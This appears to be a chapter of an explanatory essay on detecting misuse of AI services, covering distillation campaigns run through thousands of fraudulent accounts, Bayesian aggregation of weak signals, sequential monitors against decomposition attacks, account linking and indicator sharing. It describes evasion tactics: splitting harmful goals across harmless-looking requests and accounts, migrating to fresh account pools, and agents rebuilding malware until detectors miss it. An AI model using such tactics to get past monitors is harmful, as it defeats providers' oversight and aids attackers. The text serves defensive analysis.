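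Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. The report gives neither the number of accounts nor a start date, so outsiders can't calculate the detection delay. It lists no network addresses or similar evidence for checking the attribution.

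### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids others to distill Claude without permission and doesn't sell access to it in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns.

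| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | Not stated |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

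A limit on requests per account would catch only some of this misuse. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign generated nearly three million exchanges a day, or about 850 per account. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. If all 5,380 accounts took part equally, each sent between five and six requests a day, an ordinary rate.

Anthropic noticed the campaigns through similarities between accounts. In February, it reported that accounts it linked to DeepSeek had identical usage patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. It traced Moonshot's accounts partly through request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff. For the Alibaba campaign, Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that Anthropic used a fixed prompt shared by the accounts to attribute them to one coordinated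 effort.

The company banned the accounts, built classifiers to detect this kind of extraction, and began requiring some users to verify their identity. It also changed Claude to show summaries of its reasoning, which are less useful for training another model.

The total for a campaign depends on which accounts the company has linked so far. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* cites a letter of 10 June in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. If that count was complete, Alibaba must have sent at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges after 5 June, or more than two million a day. Anthropic may instead have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba later. The published totals don't show which happened.

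All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* found no public response from the three companies named in February. On 8 September, the FBI, NSA and CISA made similar accusations. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately reply.

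China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' claims groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry said distillation is a common practice that US firms also use, including on Chinese models. Its July statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, had rejected similar accusations.

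The July dispute was over the White House's claim that Moonshot built its Kimi K3 model with the help of distillation from Anthropic's Fable. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of answers. This outside evidence of a covert campaign is weak, because a model can also pick up Claude's name from text that other people have published.

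### Adding up weak evidence

*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives an example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Thousands of honest users might write something similar, but it is much harder to explain tens of thousands of variations as ordinary use when they come from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all target the same narrow ability.

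Bayes' rule shows how such evidence accumulates. The likelihood ratio of a session is its probability under misuse divided by its probability under ordinary use. If the sessions are independent given either explanation, then

odds of misuse = prior odds × ratio of session 1 × ratio of session 2 × …

Suppose that one actor in about 100,000 misuses the agent, and that each of an actor's 50 sessions is 1.3 times as likely under misuse as under ordinary use. One session raises the odds of misuse from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 77,000, which is too low to justify any action. Together, the 50 sessions multiply the odds by 1.3^50, or about 498,000, which makes misuse about five times as likely as ordinary use.

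This result depends heavily on the sessions being independent. A security tester may send similar requests in 50 sessions for one legitimate assignment. If those sessions carry only ten sessions' worth of independent evidence, the multiplier is 1.3^10, or about 14, and the odds of misuse are still only about 1 in 7,000. An average correlation of only about 0.08 between sessions can reduce the evidence by roughly this much. An operator that ignored this correlation would expect to suspend five misusers for every harmless customer, but would actually suspend about 7,000 harmless customers for every misuser.

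Sessions without the suspicious sign are evidence against misuse. If the sign appears in one of every 11 ordinary sessions, a session without it is 0.97 times as likely under misuse as under ordinary use, and about 430 such sessions cancel out the 50 suspicious ones. Adding up only the suspicious sessions would make almost any busy customer look like a misuser.

A language model can also weigh accumulated steps without explicit ratios. Chen Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. They collected harmful goals divided into harmless-looking requests, including questions, image requests and tasks for agents. Without a monitor, these requests succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average.

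The researchers then added a monitor that judged each new request together with the earlier ones. With carefully written instructions, a small model achieved a defence success rate of 93% and did better than o3-mini, a model designed for longer reasoning. It also remained effective when the sequence included unrelated requests. But the test gave the monitor the related requests as one sequence. If someone had divided them among 20 accounts, the operator would first have had to work out which accounts belonged together.

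### Deciding which accounts belong together

If someone divides 50 sessions among 25 accounts, each account has two. Each account's odds of misuse then rise only to about 1 in 59,000, although the total evidence hasn't changed. To combine that evidence, the operator needs fields that can link accounts, such as organisation, payment method, network address and account creation time. As with the account numbers earlier, keyed hashes can reveal exact matches without exposing the values.

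Several people can also share one account. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* describes an account that a reseller used to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, and one of them drafted a grant application for virus research in about an hour. The log needs an end-user field wherever the account holder's software can fill it in, though a dishonest reseller may leave it blank or invent the values.

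Even a correct link between accounts doesn't prove that one organisation controls them. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because different organisations used the same resale services. Many of the people involved were innocent. Moonshot's customers thought they were using Kimi, and the owners of stolen API keys didn't know that anyone else was using their keys.

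Linking errors can quickly become unmanageable. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If a linking rule wrongly joins two in every million pairs, it creates about a million false links. If these links fall at random, they connect about 80% of the accounts into one group.

Smaller mistakes can do serious harm too. Suppose ten managers at one firm each have five sessions with the weak sign from the earlier example. The odds of misuse are about 1 in 27,000 for each manager. If the operator treats them as one person because they share an office connection, the odds appear to be 5 to 1, and all ten may lose access to the purchasing agent on the same day.

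An operator should store each link between accounts as a separate record with its evidence, date and estimated reliability, and leave the accounts unmerged. A reviewer can then remove a bad link and recalculate the odds. One uncertain link might justify a closer look, but a suspension should require several kinds of evidence, and the user should be able to appeal it.

### A repeated contest

An adversary may change behaviour because of the monitor, whereas some changes in card fraud data, such as those caused by Christmas shopping, are unrelated to it. The defender chooses signals, sets thresholds and blocks whatever exceeds them. The adversary sees which accounts or requests fail, changes something, and tries again. The defender then has to find new signals, and the labels from the previous round may no longer describe current misuse.

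*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* gives several examples of people adapting. After Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Zhipu gave up on extracting hacking abilities from Fable and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model, which it considered less well protected. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rebuild it until the products no longer did.

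Some signals are much easier to change than others. The next table roughly ranks them and gives a harmless reason for each to appear.

| Signal | Cost to the adversary of changing it | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of requests | Very low | Many people copy a published template |
| Email or network address | Low | Colleagues share an office connection |
| Payment method | Moderate | A firm pays for many employees with one card |
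| Volume and timing | Slower work or more accounts | A company processes its data every night |
| Verified identity | High | An assistant registers accounts for a team |
| Ability sought from the model | Giving up part of the goal | Researchers study the same subject |

Security analysts have long used a similar ranking, David Bianco's 2013 "pyramid of pain". A signal that adversaries can easily change is still useful until they learn that it matters, as the fixed prompt in the Alibaba campaign shows. Signals that are harder to change last longer, but the last row also describes many legitimate customers. An operator could combine a hard-to-change signal with several easily changed ones to distinguish adversaries from those customers.

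A threshold also affects the adversary's costs. Suppose that a campaign needs V exchanges a day and keeps each account just below a daily limit of T. If a new account costs c dollars and lasts L days before other signals lead to a ban, then

cost of accounts per day = (V / T) × (c / L)

The next table assumes a campaign of three million exchanges a day and a million ordinary accounts, of which 100 exceed 1,000 exchanges a day and 10,000 exceed 100.

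| Defence | Adversary's accounts | Adversary's cost per day | Ordinary accounts over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit 1,000; $5 per account; ban after ten days | 3,000 | $1,500 | 100 |
| Limit lowered to 100 | 30,000 | $15,000 | 10,000 |
| Ban after one day | 3,000 | $15,000 | 100 |
| Identity checks raise the price to $50 | 3,000 | $15,000 | 100 |

All three changes cost the adversary the same amount, but lowering the limit flags a hundred times as many ordinary customers. Identity checks avoid those flags but burden honest users and require the operator to store sensitive documents. None of the changes is certain to stop a wealthy company, for which $15,000 a day may be a small expense.

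The adversary also learns from each ban that something gave the account away. Anthropic says it tries to attribute resale accounts to an organisation so that it can act against the whole campaign, instead of banning them one by one. Waiting reveals less, but the misuse continues in the meantime. A few more days of copied answers may be acceptable, but waiting is much harder to justify while someone is breaking into hospitals or government agencies. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them.

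Defenders also learn mainly from the adversaries they catch. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Such a sample can show how caught attackers work, but it leaves out everyone who avoided detection. A monitor trained on it would have the same bias as the quick labels in card fraud, with the added problem that adversaries try to stay out of the sample.

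### What a fall in alerts means

Suppose alerts about misuse fall from 200 to 50 a week after an operator tightens its rules. The adversaries may have given up (deterrence), moved to another company (departure), or found a way to continue unnoticed (evasion). The monitor may also have stopped working, as it did on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The operator can't identify the cause from the alert count, so it needs measurements that don't depend on the monitor's alerts.

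The operator can reserve some signals for measurement, recording them but never blocking anyone because of them, so that adversaries get no feedback about them. If 100 accounts a week matched such a signal before a change in enforcement and 95 still do afterward, evasion is more likely than deterrence. This method leaves some known misuse unblocked, so it is unsuitable where each case could do serious harm.

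| Explanation | Signals kept for measurement | Similar activity at other companies | Test cases of the old misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Fall | No rise | Still trigger alerts |
| Departure | Fall | Rises | Still trigger alerts |
| Evasion | Change little | No clear change | Still trigger alerts |
| Faulty monitor | Change little | No clear change | Trigger no alerts |

Several explanations can be true at once. Zhipu reportedly switched from Fable partly to another company and partly to an older Claude model. Someone who watched only the alerts for Fable would have seen an improvement, while an operator that compared all its models could have noticed some of the traffic moving. Even when all the available measurements really do fall, an adversary may have learned to avoid every one of them.

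Random audits avoid this problem because nobody can predict which sessions reviewers will read. Since a random sample seldom includes rare misuse, the operator could audit a higher share of sessions from groups that adversaries are likely to use, such as new accounts from resale services, and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

A gradual rollout can help measure deterrence. The operator might require identity checks from a random half of new customers and compare misuse in the two halves. But adversaries who fail the check may open accounts in the other half, which makes the check look more effective than it is. The operator can compare total misuse before and after the rollout to see whether this displacement explains the difference.

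### Sharing indicators between companies

An operator can't use its own logs alone to measure how often misusers leave for other services. Companies therefore exchange indicators, facts that help others recognise the same actor, such as a network address, a web domain or a pattern of requests. Anthropic shares indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. According to The Insider, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began exchanging data on copying attempts in April 2026 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

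Some campaigns are divided among several providers from the start. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic describes a network of more than 20 dating apps that used Claude to play invented people. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 users. Another company's model suggested replies for paid human workers, and a third company's model generated profile pictures. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and no provider could see the whole operation from its own records. Anthropic shared its findings with the other providers.

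The gain from combining evidence can be large. Suppose that the prior odds are again 1 in 100,000 and that two companies each hold evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Each company alone would arrive at odds of 1 in 100, too low for a ban, but if their evidence is independent, combining it gives odds of 10 to 1. If the second company became suspicious only because the first had sent it a warning, the odds remain 1 in 100. A company that shares an indicator should therefore name the original source and state what that source observed directly, so that others don't mistake a repeated report for independent confirmation.

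Privacy is the most obvious objection to companies sharing this data. Network addresses, payment details and email addresses can identify people, and users who gave these to one company may not expect its competitors to receive them. A false link between accounts also does more harm when companies share it, because an innocent person may lose access to several services at once without learning where the accusation came from.

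Sharing indicators also raises concerns under competition law because the companies involved are rivals. An agreement on whom to exclude could become a boycott of another competitor or reveal commercially useful facts about customers. The Chinese ministry makes a broader version of this argument when it accuses the US of using distillation as a pretext to protect a monopoly. Anthropic sees the legal risk as an obstacle to legitimate cooperation. Music Business Worldwide reports that, in its June letter, Anthropic asked Congress to make sharing indicators easier.

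Companies can reduce both problems by sharing only the indicator, the behaviour observed, the date and the degree of confidence, not conversations or customer lists. Each company should then check the indicator against its own logs and decide for itself what to do about the account. Indicators also need an expiry date, because an adversary can abandon a network address within a day and the next person to use it may be innocent.
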